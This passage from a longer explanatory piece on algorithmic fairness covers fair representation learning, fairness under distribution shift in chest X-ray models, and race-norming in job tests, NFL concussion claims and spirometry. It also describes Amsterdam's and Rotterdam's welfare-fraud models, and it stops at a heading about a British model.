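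No bank will ever have applicants like those in the first proof, who are all copies of two people. If the population changes only a little, any rule's fairness changes only a little too. For example, if replacing 10% of each group's members would turn the old population into the new one, the share of a group that a rule picks can change by at most 10 percentage points, so the gap between two groups can grow by at most 20. This limit applies to every rule, but it is useful only to someone who knows roughly how different the new population will be.

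Lechner and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can achieve demographic parity if they have data from the population in which people will later use the representation. They say most earlier papers with positive results assume the designer has such data, often implicitly.

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, worked out what a dataset's designer can guarantee without knowing the later tasks. Hiding the group is not enough to equalise error rates. Suppose half of each group passes a test and half of each group would repay a loan. In group A, everyone who passes would repay, and in group B, no one who passes would. A person's group can't be inferred from the test result. A lender who accepts everyone who passes satisfies demographic parity, but accepts all of A's repayers and none of B's.

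Shen and colleagues therefore add a second condition, which is that the representation must predict the outcome well. The test fails it, because across both groups together it predicts repayment no better than a coin flip. They prove that if both conditions hold approximately, seven measures of unfairness are all limited:

unfairness ≤ C × max(α, β)

Here α measures how much the two groups' representations differ, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and β measures how far the outcome is from being perfectly predictable. C depends on the base rates, the group sizes and the measure of unfairness. If the base rates differ, α and β can't both be zero, which is another form of Zhao and Gordon's unavoidable loss.

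The guarantee doesn't cover outcomes that the representation predicts badly. Shen and colleagues consider this a small loss because people are unlikely to use inaccurate predictions. That is optimistic, since an organisation may not know how inaccurate its predictions are.

The newest method lets the designer choose the limit. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, start from the fact that the later user who can cause the largest parity gap is the one who tries to guess people's group. If even that user can't exceed the limit, nobody can. Their method works as follows:

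1. The designer chooses a maximum gap and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 10%.
2. The program sets aside part of the data and uses the rest to find a representation that should stay within the limit.
3. It trains a second model, the adversary, to predict each person's group from the representation.
4. It runs the adversary on the data it set aside and calculates how large the gap could plausibly be in the whole population.
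5. It releases the representation if that figure is within the limit. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't test another candidate, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

Luo and colleagues repeated this 20 times for each limit on three datasets. The method found a solution at least 90% of the time and stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time. Six competing methods either broke the limit in at least 10% of runs or gave less accurate predictions. Several met the limit on validation data but broke it on test data, so their fairness was overfitted. The limits were not always strict, however. They ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points for income and sex in Adult, but from 16 to 48 points for the five marital-status groups in a larger income dataset.

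Their guarantee covers new tasks, because demographic parity doesn't depend on the outcome. But it assumes that the trained adversary is nearly as good as the best possible one and that later cases come from the same population. They leave changes in people's features or groups to future work.

So Zemel and colleagues' promise partly holds. Someone who knows the population can prepare data that keep the parity gap small for any later task. If the aim is equal error rates, the guarantee covers only tasks that can be predicted well from the data. Neither guarantee holds if the data go to a bank or hospital with a very different population.

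### Which changes cause the damage?

Some fairness measures survive some changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) covers the case in which only the groups' base rates change. People with the same outcome in the same group look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them. Equalised odds then survives, because a rule still picks the same share of positives and the same share of negatives in each group. Demographic parity usually doesn't survive, because the share of a group that the rule picks is

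TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where p is the group's base rate. Suppose a rule picks 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives in both groups, and both base rates are 40%. It picks 44% of each group. If a recession cuts group B's base rate to 20%, it picks 32% of group B, and there is a gap of 12 points. The paper proves that, apart from degenerate cases, no useful rule satisfies demographic parity both before and after such a change. It proposes estimating the new base rates from the new population's records, which doesn't require knowing anyone's outcome, and then choosing new cut-offs. Someone therefore has to make the correction again in each new place.

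Distribution shift can also be the reason for removing group information. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved that if new cases come from the same population as the training data, removal either has no effect or makes predictions worse. Their argument assumes that an ordinary model keeps group information only when it helps to predict the outcome, in which case it would help with the new cases too. Removal can improve accuracy only if the link between group and outcome is spurious and disappears in the new population.

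Real networks don't meet that assumption exactly. Glocker and colleagues found that even an untrained network's calculations contain information about race. But removing information that a model isn't using can't improve its predictions, so the practical conclusion is much the same.

Jones and colleagues then trained 660 networks on chest X-rays, skin images and eye images. They treated the original data as unbiased and damaged one group's training records by leaving some out, corrupting the images or corrupting the labels. They compared ordinary training with training that removes information about the group. With undamaged training data, removing group information never clearly improved accuracy for either group. They tested the networks trained on damaged data on undamaged images. Here, removing group information helped the group with damaged records mainly when its images had been corrupted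 and the group was easy to recognise. When the group was hard to recognise, it made the networks substantially less accurate for both groups.

These biases were artificial. Jones and colleagues explain that a more realistic test is difficult because it would require biased data for training and unbiased data for testing, and anyone who had the unbiased data could train on them instead.

### From one hospital to others

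Hospitals can at least test whether fairness in one place carries over to another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports on 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, one for each combination of four tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starting points. The tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, or to recognise an X-ray with no finding. The attributes were age, race, sex, and race and sex together.

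The study compared ordinary training with five fairness methods. One resampled the training images to balance the groups, which is preprocessing. The other four changed the training itself, and two of these used an adversary to remove information about the group from the network's internal calculations. The study therefore tested fairness methods in general, not only data balancing.

The researchers measured fairness by the error most likely to harm a patient, which is missing a disease or calling an ill patient healthy. In Boston, the methods worked well. The share of enlarged hearts that ordinary networks missed differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Some fairness methods closed this gap while keeping similar AUROCs, but fairer models did worse on other measures, such as how closely predicted risks matched actual risks in each group.

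The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but below 0.5, so fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide in only half of the combinations. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of race and sex. Apart from Boston, only the Stanford collection records race, so the findings about race depend on that one hospital.

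A model that is fair in one place can become unfair in another if its error rate rises more for one group than for the other. The new gap equals the old gap plus the difference between the two rises. One network trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding had almost no gap between women and men there. In Boston, the share of ill patients it called healthy rose by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 among men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Nobody could have found this gap by studying the Stanford data alone.

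The study also gives some support to removing group information. The researchers compared ways of choosing a network using only data from the place where they had trained it, across 42 combinations of new collection, task and attribute. On average, choosing the network whose internal calculations contained the least information about patients' groups led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the network with the smallest gap in the original place. Of the six training methods, one that removes group information with an adversary had the smallest average gap in new places.

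This seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues, who found that removal rarely helped. But they measured accuracy in each group, while the X-ray study measured the gap between groups. A gap can also shrink because a model gets worse for the group it used to perform better on. The X-ray researchers excluded networks with much lower overall accuracy, which limits this problem but does not rule it out.

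### Later evidence from X-rays

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that X-ray models consistently did worse on images from other hospitals, whatever the type of network. The models typically still found most of the sick patients but wrongly flagged more healthy ones. This suggests that much of the trouble comes from the cut-off above which a model reports a disease, and that a cut-off chosen at one hospital doesn't suit another. The paper measured accuracy and did not test fairness.

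In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from the Boston and Stanford collections, using one cut-off per model for all patients. They found no statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups at either hospital, although their tests could have missed moderate differences. But false positives differed between groups. In Boston, the typical model wrongly flagged 12 more of every 100 X-rays without the disease in the worst-affected racial group than in the least affected. At Stanford, the gap was 6. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 in Boston and 3 at Stanford.

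The pattern was the same in 299 further models, and the gap remained even in those that used networks pretrained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test a remedy, but they suggest that developers and hospitals examine the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. The same models had a gap twice as large in Boston as at Stanford, so each hospital would have to examine the cut-offs with its own patients.

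## Is it fair to normalise scores separately for each race?

A hospital that sets a separate cut-off for each racial group could make the same decisions by using one cut-off and adding points to one group's scores. Within-group normalisation adjusts scores by a fixed rule, scoring each person relative to their own group so that equal ranks in different groups get equal scores. American institutions did this by race for decades in job placement, brain-injury claims and breathing tests, a practice usually called race-norming.

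Suppose two groups take a test. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 in both, but the average is 75 in group A and 65 in group B. A raw score of 70 is at about the 31st percentile in A and the 69th in B. If an employer sees only these within-group percentiles, a person from B with 70 looks as good as a person from A with 80.

The method in effect adds 10 points to every score in group B, on the assumption that the gap is not part of what the test should measure. If patients' temperatures in one hospital ward averaged one degree higher than in the ward next door, subtracting a degree would correct the readings if the ward's thermometer read too high, but would hide an infection if one were spreading. Staff could not tell which was happening from the readings alone, so they would need other evidence, such as a second thermometer. The disparate impact remover, which moves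 both groups to a midpoint, depends on the same assumption.

### Aptitude tests for job seekers

In the 1980s the US Employment Service encouraged state job offices to rank applicants using the General Aptitude Test Battery. Gottfredson (1994) criticises how the service scored the test in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*. Black applicants averaged about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. The service therefore converted raw scores to percentiles within each group. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. Employers saw the percentile without being told which group it was based on.

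According to Gottfredson, the service feared that employers would avoid a test that selected few Black applicants, because American law lets people challenge unequal results. The Justice Department saw the scoring as discrimination against everyone else and threatened to sue. In 1986 the service agreed not to expand the system until a National Academy of Sciences committee had reviewed it.

The committee gave its reasoning in the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* (1989). It found that the test predicted job performance only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.3 with supervisors' ratings (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The test did not underpredict Black workers' performance, and may have slightly overpredicted it, so by the usual technical standard it was not biased against them.

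But a weak test makes many mistakes, and the committee used a study of carpenters to show how these could fall on one group. The carpenters already had jobs, so the researchers could compare their test results with their supervisors' ratings. The last column shows what an adjustment would do in Gottfredson's simulation.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters | Black carpenters, adjusted scores |
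|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who pass the test | 60 of 71 (85%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Poor workers who pass the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| People who pass who are good workers | 60 of 69 (87%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |

Without an adjustment, half of the good Black carpenters fail the test, compared with 15% of the good white ones. The committee stressed that able people of any race face this risk if they have low scores, but more Black workers have low scores. It concluded that the test's shortcomings should not fall hardest on groups that discrimination had already burdened.

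The committee also worked out how many points would give equally good workers the same chance. If m is the gap between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between score and performance, then

points to add = (1 − r²) × m

Take m = 1 and r = 0.3, and suppose that a given score predicts the same performance in both groups.

1. A gap of 1 in average scores then goes with a gap of only 0.3 in average performance.
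2. A Black worker who performs as well as the average white worker is 0.3 above the Black average in performance, and so will typically be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 above the Black average in score.
3. This worker's expected score is therefore 0.91 below that of an equally good white worker.

Within-group normalisation adds 1.0, which is almost the same. If the test predicted performance perfectly, r would be 1 and the formula would add nothing, but within-group normalisation would still add 1.0.

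The committee expected the adjustment to make scores only slightly worse at predicting job performance. If job offices referred 20% of white applicants, they would refer 4% of minority applicants by raw score and 20% by within-group score. The correlation between score and performance would fall from 0.22 to 0.20. On less favourable assumptions it would fall from 0.23 to 0.18, which would matter most to an employer with 10 or 20 candidates for each job.

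The committee recommended keeping some form of adjustment but called it deceptive to give applicants percentiles without explaining that each group had its own scale. It proposed that offices refer everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted score. It also proposed telling employers which group each percentile referred to and each applicant's chance of being a better-than-average worker. If test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, that chance is 38% for someone at the 16th percentile of all applicants and 62% for someone at the 84th.

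Gottfredson replied that the committee had presented a political choice as a scientific finding. The table supports part of this. The adjustment gives good Black carpenters about the same chance of passing as good white ones, but it more than triples the number of Black workers who pass and do the job poorly, from 5 to 17. This is the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity from the example of the hundred people, and statistics can't settle which matters more. Gottfredson also pointed out that every Black and Hispanic applicant would get extra points, and that when offices pick from the top down, the points help the higher scorers most, not the low scorers whom the test had wrongly rejected.

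The carpenter figures are weaker evidence of the size of the cost because they come from 45 Black workers in one occupation. They also depend on supervisors' ratings. If supervisors rated Black carpenters unfairly, some of the workers rated "poor" were good, which is a form of label bias.

Congress ended the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Gottfredson writes that the committee's idea of fairness had appeared in material accompanying a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. The sponsors of the 1991 bill, who were already denying that it would lead to quotas, then accepted a ban. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code now prohibits adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. So an American employer can't legally score a job test using the separate cut-offs that did best in Cruz and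 Hardt's comparison.

### Brain injuries in football

The 1991 ban covered only employment, and race norms remained common in medicine. They also affected payments from the National Football League's roughly $1 billion settlement with retired players, which compensated players for dementia and other conditions linked to concussions. The tests for dementia compared a player's scores with those of healthy people, and the scoring assumed that Black people started from a lower level.

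Suppose a settlement pays anyone who scores below the 5th percentile of healthy people. With the two averages from the first example, a player qualifies with a score below about 59 if the average is 75, and below about 49 if it is 65. If two players would both have scored 70 before their careers, the one compared with the higher average qualifies after losing 12 points, and the other only after losing 22.

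Two Black former NFL players, Najeh Davenport and Kevin Henry, sued the league. First and Pen's *Race Norming Finally Removed From NFL Concussion Settlement* reports that their first tests showed serious impairment, but race-normed scoring showed less and the league denied their claims. Judge Anita Brody dismissed the lawsuit and ordered a mediator to address the problem, according to Athletic Business' *Judge Approves NFL Race Norming Concussion Settlement*. The parties agreed in October 2021 to stop using race norms, and Brody gave final approval in March 2022.

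*Judge approves plan between NFL, players to eliminate racial bias in concussion settlement* (Dale, 2022) explains that Black players whose claims had failed could then ask for rescoring or, in some cases, new tests. Critics estimated that the old scoring might have cost hundreds of players awards averaging $500,000 or more, according to WHYY's *NFL agrees to end race-based brain testing in $1B settlement*. *Judge approves fix to stem race bias in NFL concussion deal* reports that the change could cost the league an extra $100 million or more.

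Doctors used such norms to avoid misdiagnosis. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* points out that a person whose score is normal for their background can still look abnormal beside a national average, which leads to misdiagnosis. A false diagnosis of dementia seriously harms a healthy person. According to *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players*, neuropsychologists have used race norms since at least the 1990s, assuming that race may stand in for social and economic conditions that affect test scores.

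That is a better argument for taking schooling into account than for using race. Most professional footballers went to college, so the average score for all Black Americans, many of whom had poor schooling, is a bad guide to how a particular player scored before his injuries. The study of former players adjusted scores on most of its tests for age, sex and education, and left race out.

### Breathing tests

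Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. A doctor compares the result with a prediction for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and until recently often of the same race. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* describes how older formulas multiplied the prediction by 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients. Equations from 2012 replaced these fixed factors with measurements from each racial group, but still predicted values 10 to 15% lower for African Americans.

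*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* traces the practice of normalising by race to Samuel Cartwright, a 19th-century plantation doctor who measured lung function about 20% lower in enslaved Black people than in free white people. Cartwright took this as evidence that Black people were suited to slavery. Later researchers found similar gaps and tended to attribute them to innate differences, although air quality and living conditions strongly affect the lungs.

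In 2023 the American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung specialists, recommended a single lung-function equation for everyone. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that this "race-neutral" equation is a weighted average of the race-specific ones. Switching to it therefore raises some people's scores and lowers others'.

Suppose the old prediction is 4 litres for a white man and 3.52 litres for a Black man of the same age and height, and the new prediction for both is halfway between, at 3.76. Doctors often treat anything below 80% of the prediction as abnormal. A Black man who blows out 2.9 litres goes from 82% to 77%, so he now counts as impaired. A white man who blows out 3.1 litres goes from 78% to 82%, so he no longer counts as impaired.

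Studies of real patients show the same pattern. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the race-neutral equation gave 22.8% of Black patients a more severe result and 0.3% a milder one. Among white patients, 19.3% got a milder result and 0.2% a more severe one. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* also reports more abnormal results among Black patients, but notes that the size of the change depends on which equations a laboratory used before.

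Reclassifying people does not show which classification is right. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* found that leaving out race affected 37.3% of Black participants' results for one pattern of impairment, but it treated the race-specific results as correct, so it couldn't test whether they were. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* offers better evidence because it followed patients over time. Black patients whose results changed from normal to abnormal under the race-neutral equation had a similar course to those whose results were abnormal under both equations. White patients whose results changed from abnormal to normal had a similar course to those whose results were normal under both. This suggests that the race-specific equations missed some illness, although the study covered only one centre.

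### One score, opposite effects

Adding points to a group's scores helps its members when they need a high score, as for a job referral, but hurts them when they need a low one to get treatment or compensation. Race-norming raised Black applicants' scores in the job offices, which helped them find work. In the football settlement, it made Black players' scores look closer to normal, which made it harder for them to get paid.

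Lung function affects both disability payments and eligibility for some jobs, so any choice of equation has mixed effects. An analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported by Scientific American, estimated that the race-neutral equation would classify lung disease as more severe in nearly half a million Black Americans. Disability payments to Black veterans would rise by more than $1 billion a year, while payments to white veterans would fall by about half that amount. But about 750,000 Black adults would newly fail a lung standard for firefighters, and about 1.3 million white adults would newly pass it.

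Race-neutral results can also change treatment. When considering a Black patient with lung cancer, surgeons who saw these results were less likely to recommend the larger, more effective operation. Some patients could therefore miss a cure, while others could avoid dangerous complications.

The two equations predicted symptoms, hospital stays and deaths about equally well, with AUROCs that differed by at most about 0.01. As in Zink and colleagues' cancer study, the AUROCs were similar despite a large change in who is affected. Changing the equation mostly preserves the order within each group but moves whole groups across the fixed cut-offs that payments and job offers depend on.

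In 2025 the American Medical Association's guides to rating impairment, which most US states use for workers' compensation, still recommended race-based equations for lung function, according to Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function*. The next update was due to remove those equations. The researchers who proposed the change also want a remedy for workers whose impairment the equations understated.

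### What would settle the question?

To judge whether group norms are fair, it helps most to know whether the cause of the gap in scores also affects people's health or ability to do the job. Group norms remove an error if the cause affects only the scores, but they hide a real difference if it affects both.

For lungs, body shape is a cause of the first kind, since a person with a shorter trunk may have smaller but healthy lungs. Polluted air is a cause of the second kind. Both probably contribute. In the lung-function study discussed earlier, body measurements replaced most of what race had added in American data, but race still added a lot in British data. Basing the norm on healthy people does not solve the problem, because polluted air may have damaged the lungs of people who have no symptoms yet, and their results then help set the norm.

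A common norm also avoids having to put everyone in a racial group. In the study of changing laboratory equations, technicians sometimes guessed a patient's race, and the "Black" group combined African Americans with immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean. *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports* (Hughes, 2024) suggests, as a compromise, that the laboratory note a patient's ethnic origin on the report without adjusting the results, so that the doctor can take it into account without relying on an arbitrary correction.

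On accuracy, the evidence mostly favoured common norms for the aptitude test, because the same raw score predicted about the same job performance in both groups. This could be true even if poor schooling caused the gap, since it could lower both scores and performance. The case for group norms was about who should be harmed by a weak test's mistakes, and the cause of the gap can't settle that. JTA's *ADL Hails Ban on Race Norming* (1991) reports a different objection to group norms from the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, which argued that ranking minority applicants only against each other implies that they cannot compete with everyone else.

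In the football case, what mattered was how much each player had declined, and his schooling before his career is not part of that decline. This supports adjusting for a player's starting point, but race is a poor way to estimate it. A league could instead test every player when he joins and compare later scores with that first result. Doctors can do the same with breathing tests for workers exposed to dust, if they take the first measurement before the damage begins.

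## What happened when Amsterdam rebalanced the data behind its welfare-fraud model?

The race-norming disputes were about adjusting people's scores. Amsterdam's city government tried adjusting the training data instead, hoping this would make the scores fair. Between 2019 and 2023 it built and tested Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of defrauding the childcare benefits system.

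This case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code and several versions of the model. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025), an audit by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, compares the model before and after the city rebalanced the data. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story through the people involved.

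### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to refer the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to a meeting and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to make the caseworker's decision instead, with fewer referrals and a smaller share of them mistaken. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

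The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. None of the features recorded sex, nationality or age, and the city also left out postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. The city chose a type of model whose scores are easy to trace back to individual features. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, one enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second carried out any investigation, and someone from another department made the decision.

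The training data were 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. More than 50% had the positive label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement, so they could have been biased against immigrants.

### Four ways to count wrong flags

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

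| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with sound applications (the false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three rows are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The measures conflict, as they did in the example of the hundred people, because the two groups' base rates are so far apart. Dividing the second row by the third gives the share of each group with sound applications, 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones, so about 60% and 47% had the positive label. Base rates this high also suggest that the figures describe people the city had already investigated, since few ordinary applicants have anything seriously wrong with their applications.

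The city decided to equalise the measure in the second row. An investigation is a burden on someone who has done nothing wrong, and the city wanted each group to carry the same share of that burden. It rejected the measure in the last row because it thought this reflected the model's efficiency but not the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The chosen measure is also easier to calculate, because the city only needs to know how many people applied and which flags were wrong. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many unflagged applications were sound, and nobody normally investigates those.

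But it makes the model look better than it is for a group with few sound applications. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure to 13.70% and changed nothing else, a non-Dutch person with a sound application would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch person. This matters much less among ordinary applicants, because nearly all their applications are sound and the second and third rows are therefore almost the same.

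By the city's measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people than Dutch people, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also ran the same test on its own caseworkers, which governments rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

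### Rebalancing the data

The team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't fix this, so they applied reweighing to the training data. Among people with the positive label, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and they did the reverse among people with the negative label. They did not try to correct any other difference.

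The model had never been given anyone's nationality, but its 15 features could still act as proxies. Reweighting the training data removed the benefit of using them that way. In the new tests, the gaps between Western and non-Western applicants and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants nearly disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

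However, the gap in the last row of the table grew substantially. After the reweighing, the model flagged fewer non-Dutch applicants, leaving those with the strongest signs of a problem, so these flags were more often right. It flagged more Dutch applicants, including some with weaker signs, so those flags were more often wrong. Flags on Dutch applicants had already been wrong more often before the reweighing, so both changes widened the gap.

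The measures can't all be equal here, but improving one doesn't have to make another worse. Flagging fewer non-Dutch people and more Dutch people also brings the first row closer to equality, and a more accurate model could shrink all the gaps together. Lighthouse Reports' claim that a trade-off like this is "mathematically guaranteed" is therefore too strong.

Parents also fared worse after the reweighing. The first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and the gap widened. The city's bias analysis had missed this because it did not cover whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had similarly warned that a correction for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

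### The pilot

The city then used the model on live applications for about three months in mid-2023 (April to July according to the register, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias came back in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model's main purpose was to reduce the number of investigations, but it increased them, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'.

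In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Why did the bias change direction?

The cut-off of 0.56 explains why the model flagged too many people. Suppose half of the training cases were positive and the model's scores were accurate for those cases. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% of real applicants are positive, the starting odds are about 13 times lower (7 to 93 instead of 50 to 50), so an applicant with that score has odds of about 0.1, or about a 9% chance of being positive. The cut-off would have to be about 0.93 to flag only people who are more likely than not to have a problem. The 7% is a rough figure based on the share that caseworkers flagged, but the mismatch is large whatever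 the exact share. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could easily have solved this part of the problem.

The fall in the base rate can't alone explain why the wrong flags moved to Dutch applicants. In the earlier tests, the reweighed model wrongly flagged about the same share of each group. Given the base rates implied by the table, a non-Dutch person with a sound application was therefore about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as a Dutch person with one. In the pilot, nearly all applications should have been sound, so if the error rates had stayed the same, non-Dutch people would have got more of the wrong flags. They got fewer, so either the error rates changed on live applicants or the result was partly chance.

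The error rates could easily have changed, because the city had labels only for people its staff had chosen to investigate. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 70 in each group have a serious error in their application. Caseworkers investigate group A only when the evidence is strong, and find errors in 40 of 50 cases. In group B they act on weaker evidence, and find errors in 40 of 100 cases. In the training data, 80% of the cases from A and 40% of those from B have errors, although the two groups make errors equally often. A model trained on these records will treat any proxy for group A as evidence of an error, because caseworkers required stronger evidence before investigating that group.

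Amsterdam's figures fit this explanation. Caseworkers wrongly investigated non-Dutch applicants less often, non-Dutch people had a higher base rate in the labelled data, and the first model flagged them more. The figures would also fit a real difference between the groups, or caseworkers wrongly labelling immigrants as investigation-worthy, which Lighthouse Reports considers possible.

Reweighing would remove the difference between 80% and 40%, which is the right thing to do in the invented example. But it can't add the 1,850 people whom nobody investigated, and most applicants resemble them. The training data include sound applications only if they looked suspicious to a caseworker. The weights were therefore balanced for a population the model would never be used on.

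Weerts (2026) writes more generally in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that reweighting data can sometimes correct for this kind of selection if the records cover enough of the population. Usually, though, an organisation has to collect new data by selecting people at random, and Dutch public bodies increasingly do this. Weerts also interviewed 14 data professionals in and around the Dutch public sector and found that none used debiasing methods. Several were reluctant to, and the preferred approach was to find the cause of a difference and deal with that.

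Chance may also have played a part. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. That would be 80 men, and 22% more would be 98 women. Chance alone would often produce a difference of 18 people in groups of this size. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men instead, the difference would be 35 people, which is about the usual threshold for statistical significance.

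The staff who judged the flags may also have been biased. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged before. If investigators clear women and Dutch applicants more readily than others, these groups will have more "wrong" flags whether a caseworker or a model flags them.

The audit can't show which explanation is right. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals. Lighthouse had to trust these totals, though they largely matched the city's internal reports. The totals divide applicants in eight ways, including by sex, Dutch citizenship and parenthood, but don't combine these categories, so nobody can use them to check de Zwart's worry about migrant women.

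The city also could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, so leakage may have made the model look better than it was. The figures for the reweighed model differ from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain, although both sets support the same conclusions.

### Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a much less careful model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. It referred the highest scorers, about 1,000 people a year, for investigation. In an earlier audit, Lighthouse Reports found that the model used 315 features, including age, sex, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. According to the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection.

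Rotterdam's code contained a script for checking whether any sex, age group, district or relationship status was overrepresented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. It says that similar internal assessments later found bias, and that it changed the model's features four times without being able to remove it. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city paused the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results.

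Rotterdam had the same mismatch as Amsterdam. About half of the people in its training data had broken the rules, whether deliberately or by mistake, compared with only about 21% of those it investigated at random. The rest of the training data came from methods such as anonymous tips and campaigns aimed at one kind of person, for example all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports explains that this can mislead a model even if no caseworker is prejudiced. If tips uncover more fraud than campaigns do, and more of the tips are about women, the model will link being a woman with fraud.

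The data also had only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Age was the model's most important feature, and younger people got higher scores, but for the youngest recipients this pattern was based on very few people.

The auditors tested the model by making two copies of the training data and changing one characteristic for everybody. People were 2.22 times as likely to score above the cut-off with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men, and an invented migrant mother was more than five times as likely as an invented single Dutch man. This method shows how the features affect the score, but some of the invented people have unlikely combinations of characteristics. The city also withheld the outcomes, so the auditors couldn't calculate error rates or tell whether the model was wrong more often about any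 group. The Amsterdam audit could calculate error rates because Amsterdam ran the calculations itself.

### A British model judged by a different measure

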